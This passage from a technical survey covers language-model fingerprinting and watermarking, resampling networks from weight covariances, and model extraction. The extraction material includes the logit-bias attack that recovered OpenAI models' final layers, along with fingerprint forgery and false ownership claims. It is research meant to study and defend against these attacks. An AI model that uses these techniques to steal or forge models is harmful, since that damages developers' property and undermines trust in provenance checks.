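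The invariants worked well in tests on ordinary models. *HuRef* compared 51 fine-tuned models with 18 possible base models and picked the right one every time. However, the method always picks the most similar candidate, so it would pick one even if the true base were missing. Among 28 models that the paper treats as independent, all but three of the 378 pairs had similarities between −10 and 10 percent. The highest, 46 percent, was between two sizes of Meta's OPT model. By comparison, the least similar descendant of LLaMA-7B had a similarity of 83 percent to it. Four 350-million-weight models that differed only in their seeds had similarities of about 2 percent, so the invariants can distinguish instances as well as families.

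A later method from some of the same researchers did even better. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, but 90 pairs are too few to establish a very low false-match rate. If 3 percent of unrelated pairs matched, a test of 90 independent pairs would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding no matches. At that rate, searching a registry of a million models for one model's relatives would return about 30,000 unrelated models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, which uses 29 pairs to compare its method with others, lists false matches in large registries as an open problem.

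### Tracing a model to its starting weights

The direction of the weights becomes stable only late in training. *HuRef* compared checkpoints 50,000 steps apart and found a similarity of 56 percent near the beginning of a run and 94 percent near the end. In the tests by Tong and colleagues, *HuRef*'s invariants failed to identify the descendant trained on computer code, which had a similarity of only 12 percent.

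*SeedPrints*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, looks for a fingerprint that is present before training begins. An untrained language model favors some tokens over others when choosing the next one. When Tong and colleagues gave an untrained model 10,000 random sequences, about 20 percent of the tokens accounted for its choices on 80 percent of the inputs. Its preferences depended on the random seed used to set its initial weights. Training changes these preferences almost completely, but they keep a rank correlation of about 0.006 with those of the starting model, slightly more than chance would produce.

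A correlation that small is invisible in a single comparison, so *SeedPrints* combines many:

1. Give both models the same random inputs and record their outputs.
2. For each model, find the output positions with the lowest average scores, and keep those that both models share.
3. For each shared position, rank the inputs by the relative score each model gives that position, and measure how well the two rankings agree.
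4. Test whether the agreement is higher than it would be for pure noise. If noise would produce such a result less than 1 percent of the time, declare the models related.

Tong and colleagues trained models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens. The test matched every trained model to its own starting weights and did not match any of the pairs with different seeds that they list. It also gave the right answer in all four cases of further training on stories or code, including those where the standard deviations had failed. On LeafBench, which has 696 model pairs covering fine-tuning, quantization, merging and other changes, it did as well as the best earlier method, with nearly perfect results. Tong and colleagues argue that most earlier tests covered only models after fine-tuning, where detection is easier, and may have given a false sense of safety.

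*SeedPrints* can't extract a seed from a model. It has to compare the model with the starting weights or with another model trained from them. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also uses seed-dependent preferences as a fingerprint and has the same limit. It notes that an examiner with only two trained models can't observe the original preferences directly.

A match also doesn't show what data a model was trained on or how capable it is. The test detects the link between a trained model and its starting weights, so the untrained starting weights match too. As with the standard deviations, a forger could therefore produce a match without having the trained model, by regenerating the starting weights from the architecture and seed, provided that the random number generator gives the same values again.

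At the 1 percent threshold, comparing one model with a million unrelated ones would produce up to about 10,000 false matches, even if the statistics behave as intended. A much stricter threshold would help, but only if the reported probabilities are accurate when they are very small. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues address this by generating copies of a model that would have been just as likely to arise if the two models had independent starting weights. If the real model resembles the suspect more than 999 such copies do, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. The calculation is exact under stated assumptions about the architecture and training.

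### False claims of ownership

A model's developer can also be dishonest. In a false claim attack, a developer registers a fingerprint that many unrelated models will match, waits for a competitor to release a model, and accuses the competitor of copying. A timestamp on the registration doesn't prevent this, because the fraudulent fingerprint is older than the competitor's model. The attack resembles a fingerprint function that returns zero for every model, except that the developer disguises the fingerprint as a test.

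Tests based on a model's answers are especially easy to fool, because competent models often answer alike. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed this with image classifiers by choosing test images on which independent models agree unusually well. Using a method called ModelDiff and a set of dog photographs, they reduced the average distance between independent models and the developer's model from 0.131 to 0.093. Genuine copies averaged 0.108, so the independent models now appeared closer to the developer's model than the copies did. *SELF* (2025) concludes that fingerprints should come from the weights alone, but a user of a remote service can examine only its outputs, either by looking for signatures they already contain or by asking chosen questions.

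According to Shao and colleagues, the weakness arises because these tests check only whether two models agree, and any agreement counts. *FIT-Print* requires the developer to specify a target in advance. In the experiments, the target was a 16-by-16-pixel logo, or 256 bits. The developer makes small changes to a set of test images until the model's outputs encode the logo, and checks the images against modified versions of the model so that the result survives fine-tuning. One version of the method reads each bit by comparing the model's outputs for a changed image and the original. The bit is 1 if the outputs are similar enough and −1 otherwise. The developer then registers the model, the images and the logo with a verifier.

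To check a suspect model, the verifier runs it on the registered images and counts the wrong bits. *FIT-Print* accepts an error rate of up to 31.6 percent, which gives the 80 wrong bits and the chance of 1 in a billion. Both versions of *FIT-Print* recognized all 48 copies, which included fine-tuned and pruned models and models trained to imitate the original's answers. Neither version raised a false alarm in 144 comparisons with independent models. Five older methods that also rely on answers raised false alarms in 4.0 to 39.6 percent of the same comparisons, even without an attack.

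The 1-in-a-billion figure assumes random test images, but a dishonest developer would choose them carefully. Shao and colleagues therefore tried to build fraudulent images that would make independent models produce the logo, and the error rates of those models hardly changed. This is encouraging but does not prove that the fingerprint is hard to forge, and the main experiments used only two types of small image classifier.

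### Binding the answers with a hash

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) returns to using a cryptographic hash in the test. Because the owner trains the model to give particular replies, Chain & Hash is a watermark in the narrower sense, although the paper calls it a fingerprint.

The owner writes ten unusual questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner computes

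SHA-256(question ‖ all ten questions ‖ all 256 replies).

The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, selects the reply. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give each question its assigned reply. To prove ownership, the owner reveals the questions and the list. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and ask the suspect model the questions.

The hash stops a claimant from looking at how a model already answers and presenting those answers as a secret mark. Changing even one question reassigns the replies to all ten. The chance of guessing all ten assigned replies at random is 1 in 256^10, or 1 in 2^80.

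This arrangement combines exactness with tolerance. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the questions, so it can't break the hash. The tolerance lies in the number of correct replies required, and Russinovich and colleagues ask for only two out of ten. That makes an accidental match much more likely than 1 in 2^80. Unmarked models gave the expected reply to a question less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the chance of two or more correct replies is

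1 − 0.999^10 − 10 · 0.001 · 0.999^9 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000.

The estimate applies to questions that the claimant fixed in advance. A claimant who could privately try 22,000 sets of questions on a competitor's model would expect about one to pass, so it matters when the owner registered the questions. Dates also settle disputes where someone trains a second set of questions into a marked model. Both parties can then show a mark, but only the original owner's mark is in the earlier version.

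The marks held up well in tests on four language models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Storing the weights in 8 bits barely affected the marks. After substantial fine-tuning of two Llama-3-8B models, the owner usually needed only a few attempts to get two correct replies, though the worst case took 270. Rewording the model's outputs with another AI system left only two of the ten marks readable, which is the minimum the owner needs to make a claim.

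Proofs that a mark will survive fine-tuning exist only for special cases. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain components of an image network's filters stay fixed during fine-tuning, but only if the input to those filters contains no fine detail. For other cases, the evidence consists of tests against particular modifications, and many published fingerprints and watermarks fail against a determined adversary.

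## Can a trained network be rebuilt from the statistics of its weights?

Random weights that match a trained network's standard deviation in each layer still make a useless network, because standard deviations leave out how the weights vary together. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and four neurons, whose incoming weights are (1, 1), (2, 2), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). Every neuron weights its two inputs equally, so the layer's output depends only on their sum. If we redraw each weight separately with the same standard deviation, we get neurons such as (1.4, −0.9), whose output also depends on the difference between the inputs.

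Covariances preserve this pattern. When the weights average zero, the covariance for two inputs is the average, over all neurons, of the product of their weights. In this layer it is (1 + 4 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. In a layer that responds only to the difference, with weights (1, −1), (2, −2) and so on, it is −2.5, although the standard deviations are the same. Random weights drawn with the original covariance give neurons such as (0.7, 0.7) or (−2.1, −2.1), which also respond only to the sum.

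For a whole layer, the covariances form a square table C with one row and one column per input. If W is the layer's weight matrix, with one row for each of its n neurons, then

C = WᵀW / n.

In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) tested how well a network still works if its hidden layers keep only these covariances and their weights are otherwise random.

### How random layers can fit together

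Drawing each layer independently would not work, because a layer's weights have to suit the neurons that feed it. In the toy network, swapping two neurons changed the outputs unless their outgoing weights were swapped too. Replacing all the neurons with new random ones is a much bigger change, but its effect is simple in a wide layer.

Suppose a layer has n neurons with weights w_i, and σ is the non-linear operation. We can measure how similarly the layer responds to two inputs x and x′ by

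k(x, x′) = (1/n) · Σ σ(w_i · x) · σ(w_i · x′).

This is an average over random draws, so it approaches a fixed value as n grows. Two wide layers drawn from the same distribution therefore give almost the same k for every pair of inputs. Their activations (the numbers their neurons produce) then differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the weighted sums in the next layer if that layer's weights are rotated in the same way. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4) and a neuron in the next layer weights them by (1, 2), so it receives 3 · 1 + 4 · 2 = 11. Rotating the activations to (5, 0) and the weights by the same angle to (2.2, 0.4) gives 5 · 2.2 + 0 · 0.4 = 11 again.

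The rainbow model assumes that, given the earlier layers of a trained network, the neurons in a layer are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that layers depend on each other only through rotations. In the simplest version, the Gaussian rainbow model, the distribution is a multidimensional bell curve centered on zero, so its covariances determine it completely.

### Sampling a new network

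The procedure starts from a trained network:

1. Compute the covariances C_j of each hidden layer j. Run the training images through the network and record the activations φ_j of each layer. Keep the final layer θ, which turns the last activations into a score for each class.
2. Fill a matrix G₁ with independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and use it to draw the first layer of the new network: W₁ = G₁ · C₁^(1/2). (The square root of C₁ is the matrix that gives C₁ when multiplied by itself.)
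3. Run the same images through the new layer and find the rotation A₁ that brings its activations as close as possible to φ₁. A standard matrix formula gives the answer directly.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariances to match the new neurons, Ĉ₂ = A₁ᵀ · C₂ · A₁, and draw the second layer: W₂ = G₂ · Ĉ₂^(1/2).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the hidden layers are complete.
6. Rotate the final layer to match the last hidden layer.

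None of these steps uses gradient descent or the correct labels of the images.

Guth and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used scattering networks with seven hidden layers. These networks detect edges and similar patterns with fixed filters, and training only determines how to combine the filters' outputs. At the largest width, the trained network classified 92 percent of the test images correctly and the resampled network 85 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Retraining only the final layer of the resampled network with labels raised its accuracy to 89 percent.

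An accuracy of 89 percent on CIFAR-10 doesn't prove that a network's hidden layers contain anything learned, because Guth and colleagues cite a method with no trained features that reaches 90 percent. They also point out that most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83 percent, which suggests that the covariances carry some of what the network learned, but a harder task would be a better test.

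When Guth and colleagues repeated the analysis on ImageNet, a harder task with a much larger collection of photographs, the Gaussian model was inadequate at the widths people use in practice. On CIFAR-10, the resampled networks also fell further behind the trained ones as width decreased. One likely reason is that some neurons specialize in particular image features, and a random draw from the layer's overall distribution is unlikely to reproduce such neurons.

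The fixed filters matter too, because ordinary image networks learn their own filters, and a single bell curve can't produce enough variety in them. Guth and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several bell curves might work better. Their experiments cover only image classifiers, so they don't show whether anyone could resample a language model this way.

### Counting the numbers

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has one million weights. Its covariance table also has 1,000 × 1,000 entries, but the covariance of inputs a and b is the same as that of b and a, so only

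1,000 · 1,001 / 2 = 500,500

of them are distinct. At 16 bits each, they take up about one megabyte, roughly 31,000 times as much as a SHA-256 hash, and they describe only one layer.

Most of these numbers may be unnecessary. In a smaller scattering network with layers 128 neurons wide, Guth and colleagues reduced a layer's weights to about 30 directions without hurting accuracy. If 30 directions were also enough for a layer with 1,000 inputs, describing its covariances would take 29,565 numbers, still about 1,850 times the size of the hash.

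The procedure also needs the trained network's final layer and its activations on real data. Determining a rotation in 1,000 dimensions generally takes about 1,000 sets of activations with 1,000 numbers each. That is another million numbers, as many as the layer has weights, and someone has to record them while the original network still exists. Guth and colleagues always had the original network, so they showed that its exact hidden weights are replaceable, but did not show that someone who had lost the network could restore it from a short summary.

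Covariances would also be weak evidence of a model's identity. The sampling procedure produces other networks with roughly the same covariances, and for a single layer, a forger can make the match exact by first adjusting the random numbers so that their variances are 1 and their covariances are 0. An honest developer could also match them by accident. Guth and colleagues found that wide networks trained from different starting weights had similar covariances once rotated into alignment, so the covariances reflect the training recipe more than the particular network.

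### What coarser statistics reveal

Much shorter summaries can still reveal a lot about a model. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained almost 120,000 small image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, on four image datasets. They varied settings such as the learning rate, the optimizer and the share of the data used for training, and tried to predict each network's test accuracy without running it.

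The best predictions came from 56 numbers per network. Each of the four layers has two groups of parameters, its connection weights and its biases, and for each group the researchers computed the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. For each set of images, they fitted a predictor to 15,000 networks and tested it on the other 15,000 or so. They measured its success by

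R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (mean squared error of the best constant guess).

The predictor's R² ranged from 0.984 to 0.993, and it stayed above 0.9 even when the predictor used only seven numbers to describe the whole network.

Part of this success comes from recognizing failed training runs, which are common in the collection. On one image set, the largest bias in the final layer was enough to separate strong networks from those barely better than guessing, at least for two of the three optimizers. Predictions also became less reliable for unfamiliar networks. A predictor fitted to networks trained on one image set could still rank networks trained on another, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. For much larger networks, where only statistics of the final layer were used, the correlations with test accuracy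 fell to between 0.28 and 0.59.

Weights can also reveal how a model was trained. Unterthiner and colleagues discuss a study by Eilertsen and colleagues, also from 2020, that predicted training settings from weights and likewise found each layer's statistics useful. *W2T* (2026) applied the idea to LoRA adapters, small add-ons that modify an existing model. It uses an adapter's weights to classify it, predict its numerical properties and find similar adapters, but leaves open how to generate new adapters from the same representation.

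A laboratory that publishes such statistics for a secret model may therefore reveal roughly how good the model is and how it was made. But nobody can rebuild the model from them. Shuffling the connection weights within each layer leaves all 56 numbers unchanged, so the predictor would predict the same accuracy for the shuffled network, even though that network would almost certainly no longer work. The predictions are reliable only for weights that come from ordinary training, and a forger could produce weights in some other way.

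### Networks that generate weights

Another approach is to train a generator on the weights of many trained networks, much as an image generator learns from photographs. In weight diffusion, the generator receives these weights with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To produce a new network, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has a full set of weights. Some methods first compress the weights into a shorter list of numbers and apply diffusion to that.

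*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) use a related technique called flow matching. During training, it connects random noise w₀ to a trained network's weights w₁ by a straight line,

w_t = (1 − t) · w₀ + t · w₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The generator sees a point w_t on the line and learns to predict the direction w₁ − w₀. For a weight that starts at 0.2 and should end at 1.0, the halfway point is 0.6 and the correct direction is 0.8. Many lines pass close to any given point, so the generator learns an average direction. To generate a network, it starts from new noise and follows these directions in small steps.

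The generated networks often perform well, but a generator could achieve this by copying the networks it learned from. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested four generators for copying. They measured the distance from each generated network to the most similar network in the training collection, and compared it with the usual distance between a network in the collection and its own nearest neighbor.

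| Generator | Training collection | Generated network to nearest in collection | Network in collection to nearest other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | Image classifiers with different starting weights | 8.11 | 50.0 |
| G.pt | Checkpoints from tens of thousands of training runs | 2.25 | 3.64 |
| HyperDiffusion | Networks that each encode a 3D airplane shape | 7.03 | 109.5 |
| P-diff | 300 consecutive checkpoints from one run | 5.4 | 0.3 |

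The first three generators produced networks that were closer to the collection than its members were to each other, and that behaved like copies. For example, classifiers from Hyper-Representations gave the same answer as the nearest network in the collection on 98.5 percent of test images, compared with 75.6 percent for neighboring networks within the collection. Adding noise to an existing network worked about as well as any of the three generators at producing a network that was both different and accurate.

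P-diff's networks look original in the table only because its 300 checkpoints are almost identical, whereas networks trained separately for the same task were about 44 apart. P-diff's networks clustered around the average of its checkpoints, and averaging 16 checkpoints produced networks with accuracy and mistakes similar to theirs.

Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce the copying by changing the generators' size, training time and regularization, but none of these changes reduced it much without making the generated networks worse. They also added copies of HyperDiffusion's training networks with the neurons reordered, hoping it would learn to ignore the order. Adding even one reordered copy of each network stopped HyperDiffusion from producing recognizable shapes.

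In a September 2026 follow-up, *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, Piven, Eitan and colleagues built this symmetry into the generator. They represent each network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the connections between them, so reordering a network's neurons only reorders the generator's output. They trained the generator on 50,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with its own random seed. The generated classifiers averaged 75.3 percent accuracy, compared with 79.6 percent for the originals.

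The generated networks don't appear to be copies. Piven and colleagues matched up the neurons and found that the cosine similarity between a generated network's weights and those of its closest match in the collection averaged 0.63, about the same as the 0.61 between independently trained networks. Copies with a little added noise scored 0.995. They also trained a version of the generator on 100,000 networks covering 20 tasks, and its networks averaged 82.2 percent accuracy, against 83.2 percent for the originals. All these networks were fairly small, though. Piven and colleagues say that generating the weights of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems, is an open challenge.

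For language models, researchers have mainly tried generating LoRA adapters, which are much smaller than the models themselves. An adapter stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the smallest adapter needs only 2,000 numbers instead of a million. One generator, Drag-and-Drop LLMs, turns example prompts for a task directly into an adapter. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), generated adapters usually perform worse than adapters from ordinary fine-tuning, and nobody has yet demonstrated the approach at the scale of general-purpose foundation models. The user also needs the original model, because an adapter stores only changes to it.

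Covariances also matter for adapters. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied adapters that each make an image generator draw a particular synthetic face. They trained a network to compress about 5,700 of these adapters, then sampled new ones from the compressed versions. When they used only the average and standard deviation of each number, almost every sample produced the same face. Sampling along 256 directions taken from the covariances produced clearly different people. These covariances describe how numbers vary together across thousands of adapters, whereas those in the rainbow model describe the neurons of a single network. Sampling from the adapter covariances gives a plausible new face, but it can't recover the adapter for a chosen person.

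### Which kind of regeneration is possible?

None of these methods reproduces a network's weights bit for bit. The memorizing generators come closest, but they can only approximate networks whose weights were in their training data. They also need a lot of storage, and the HyperDiffusion generator has 1.4 billion weights of its own. Producing a near copy this way is more like lossy retrieval of stored weights than rebuilding a model from statistics.

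Guth and colleagues prove that if the rainbow assumptions hold, networks sampled from the same covariances converge to a single function as their layers become wider. But the proof guarantees only slow convergence. Even in the best case, layers must become 16 times wider to halve the bound on the average squared error, and for activations like those the researchers measured, the guaranteed rate of convergence is close to zero. In their experiments, activations did converge as the networks became wider, except in the last few layers of the ImageNet network.

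The CIFAR-10 result supports only the weaker claim that covariances can help regenerate most of a network's skill. The original and resampled networks could disagree on as many as 23 percent of the images, and Guth and colleagues don't report how often the networks agreed. Piven and colleagues also generated networks with skill similar to that of the originals, but they designed their method to produce new instances.

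What distinguishes one instance from another in the rainbow model is the random matrix G in each layer, which the sampling procedure replaces. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Guth and colleagues found that G was close to the layer's starting weights. Training stretched the weights along certain directions but barely changed the neurons' positions relative to each other, so that

W(trained) ≈ W(start) · Ĉ^(1/2).

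Dividing out the covariances therefore approximately recovers the starting weights from the trained ones. The same relation suggests that someone with the covariances and the original starting weights, perhaps regenerated from the seed, could get much closer to the original network than they could by drawing new random numbers. Guth and colleagues did not test this, and the result would still be an approximation.

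## What can be rebuilt from a model's outputs?

Each of a model's outputs limits what its weights could be, so an outsider with enough outputs of the right kind can sometimes solve for the weights.

### Solving for one layer

A linear layer with two inputs and one output computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

Anyone who can choose the inputs and see the exact outputs needs three queries to recover all three numbers. The input (0, 0) gives b, the input (1, 0) gives w₁ + b, and the input (0, 1) gives w₂ + b. If the outputs are 4, 6 and 1, then b is 4, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −3. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, 1,001 queries reveal all one million weights and 1,000 biases, because each query returns 1,000 numbers.

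The outputs of two linear layers in a row reveal only the product of their weights. For example, multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 1 and then by 6. Outputs reveal more when there is a ReLU between the layers, because each neuron puts a bend in the output where it switches on. The toy network's output is 6x for positive x and −5x for negative x, so its slopes reveal the products 6 and −5. But the original weight file and the rescaled one produce the same outputs for every input, so we can't tell them apart from outputs alone.

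### Small networks, neuron by neuron

With several inputs, a bend also reveals the ratio between a neuron's incoming weights. Suppose a neuron contributes 4 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) to the output. When the neuron switches on, the slope changes by 4 in the x₁ direction and by 8 in the x₂ direction, so the incoming weights must be in the ratio 1 to 2. The position of the bend then gives the bias. However, the neuron 4 · ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 3) is active on the other side of the bend and would cause the same change in slope. An attacker therefore first recovers each neuron's weights up to sign, then works out the signs separately. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and repeat the process on the second layer.

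*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress of this approach. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. But they found the signs by trying combinations, which takes exponentially longer as neurons are added, and the attack worked for at most three layers. In 2024, researchers introduced a faster way to find the signs and tested it on a network with 1.2 million weights, but they assumed that an attacker already had everything else.

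Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues then carried out the first complete attack whose running time does not grow exponentially. Their targets had eight layers of eight neurons, and the largest had about 25,000 weights. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036 percent of the original's on 73 percent of the input space. The attacker must know the network's architecture, be able to submit any numbers as input, and see complete outputs at 64-bit precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the architecture.

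Many services return only a label, such as "cat". *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. The attacker can no longer see bends in the output, so they have to look for bends in the boundary between two labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. The attacker has to find inputs that switch the neuron off, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The paper's remedy is to infer the missing weights from later layers.

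A year later, the same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, demonstrated a complete label-only attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). They extracted digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this figure doesn't measure how often the networks agree on real pictures.

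Such attacks have mostly targeted plain, fully connected networks. Extraction from labels alone is still an open problem for image networks that use max pooling, a common component, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026). Even with access to the target's gradients, internal activity and true weights, an attack by Biswas and colleagues produced copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers that agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 percent of images.

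### The last layer of a production language model

These attacks don't transfer to large language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, point out that language models accept tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, contain components such as attention that the attacks can't handle, and are far larger. They therefore started with the last layer rather than the first.

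The last layer of a language model takes a list h of d numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · h.

The scores, or logits, determine how likely each token is to come next. The model's width, d, is much smaller than its vocabulary. LLaMA-7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Suppose a model has three tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden state h = (2, 5) gives the scores 2, 5 and 7, and h = (1, −3) gives 1, −3 and −2. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so every list of scores lies in one plane. An outsider who collects enough lists will find the plane and infer that the model's width is two. The plane also determines W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible 2-by-2 matrix G, because replacing W with WG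 and h with G⁻¹h produces the same scores. When Carlini and colleagues queried the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent directions in its scores rose with the number of queries and stopped at 2,048, the model's width.

OpenAI's interface didn't show all the scores. It returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. But it also let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose, which could push an unlikely token into the top five. If adding B to the score of token i gives the log-probability y_i, and a reference token R in the same response has the log-probability y_R, then

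z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

For example, if a token with a bias of 20 has a log-probability of −0.1 and the reference token has −3.1, the first token's original score was 17 below the reference token's. Each query reveals the relative scores of four tokens, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries.

With this attack, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they extracted only the widths, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths.

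The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA-65B, it has about 262 million weights, 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer below, because the operations in between are nonlinear. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes defending against it by perturbing the scores so that they no longer reveal the width.

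*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies in theory whether queries are enough to copy a whole language model. It covers a class of simplified models that includes hidden Markov models, an early way of modeling text. According to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), Liu and Moitra have proved that queries are enough for this class under idealized assumptions.

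### Distillation: copying the skill

Someone who only wants a model's skill doesn't need its weights. In distillation, a new model, the student, learns from the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many prompts and adjusts the student's weights θ to minimize

−Σ log p_θ(answer | prompt),

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. If the teacher also reveals its probabilities, the student can learn more from each example. An image classifier that reports 70 percent cat, 25 percent lynx and 5 percent dog conveys more than the label "cat".

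Companies often distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and outsiders can do the same through a paid service. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on such services, calls this functional imitation and contrasts it with exact extraction. Commercial translation systems were among the earliest language models targeted.

The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's training data, because the teacher's answers carry over some of what it learned from that data. But the student learns only from answers to the prompts the developer included, so if none of them are about chemistry, it will have to learn chemistry from another source.

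Distillation produces a different instance. The student has its own starting weights and often a different architecture, so its weights have no particular relation to the teacher's. It doesn't reproduce the teacher's function either. Jagielski and colleagues argued that learning from answers is fundamentally limited for making an exact functional copy, and the copier described earlier failed to produce one even with all the original training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Biswas and colleagues, the distilled model matched the original's behavior less closely than their reconstruction did on three measures, although the reconstruction relied on inside information.

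This makes it hard to prove that a competitor has distilled a model. Fingerprints that trace weights to a common origin, such as *HuRef*'s invariants, would not link the student to its teacher. Similar answers are weak evidence, partly because text written by one model can reach another's training data through the web. A provider's records might show that an account collected millions of answers, but not what its owner did with them. Stronger evidence has to come from unusual answers that the teacher's developer registered in advance, as in *FIT-Print*.

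### Outputs that lie on an ellipse

The plane that reveals a model's width can also identify the model, because scores outside the plane must come from another source. But the plane makes a poor signature, because an attacker can find it from about d lists of scores and then adjust another model's scores to lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a tighter constraint.

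Nearly all current language models normalize the hidden state just before the last layer, rescaling it to a fixed length, so all normalized hidden states lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a d-dimensional ellipsoid.

In two dimensions, suppose a model stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 3 and leaves the second alone. The normalized state (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.8, 0.8), and every output (z₁, z₂) satisfies

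(z₁/3)² + z₂² = 1.

A model that stretches both coordinates by a factor of 2 could not have produced this output, because (1.8/2)² + (0.8/2)² is 0.97 instead of 1.

To check a real output, the verifier reverses the last steps of the model. Let ℓ be the log-probabilities after subtracting their average, M the last layer's matrix after subtracting each column's average, and γ and β the scaling and shift that the model applies after normalizing. The verifier computes

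x̂ = (M⁺ℓ − β) / γ,

where M⁺ reverses the multiplication by M and the division is separate for each coordinate. If x̂ has length 1, the output is on the ellipse. One prediction of one token is enough, and the verifier needs neither the prompt nor the rest of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They first moved each model's outputs into the planes of the others, so that only the ellipse could distinguish them. The outputs were always closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipse of the model that produced them. The method even distinguished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

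### What it costs to recover the ellipse

An attacker without the weights has to find the ellipse from the outputs. The general equation of an ellipse in d dimensions has

d(d + 3) / 2

unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. Five points are enough in two dimensions, but a model with a width of 4,096 requires 8,394,752 outputs. For each output, the attacker needs the log-probabilities of d tokens, and an interface like OpenAI's reveals only a few per query. The number of queries therefore grows roughly as d² · d = d³. (It actually grows slightly faster, because the attacker runs out of short prompts and has to use longer ones.) With four log-probabilities per query, a width of 4,096 would take about 8.6 billion queries.

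At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimated a cost of about $1,000 for babbage-002, which has a width of 1,536, and about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose width they put at no more than 4,650. For a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, they estimated about $16 million.

A large company could afford those queries, so the main obstacle is the calculation that follows. Fitting the ellipse means solving about d² equations with d² unknowns. With the methods Finlayson and colleagues tried, this takes time proportional to d⁶, so doubling the width d makes the calculation take 64 times as long. They recovered the ellipse of a model with one million weights and a width of 64. Extrapolating from widths of up to 256, they estimate that the calculation for a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they caution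 that this is only a rough guide. A better algorithm could shorten this considerably. SHA-256 has a much wider safety margin, because the work needed to attack it grows exponentially with the length of the hash.

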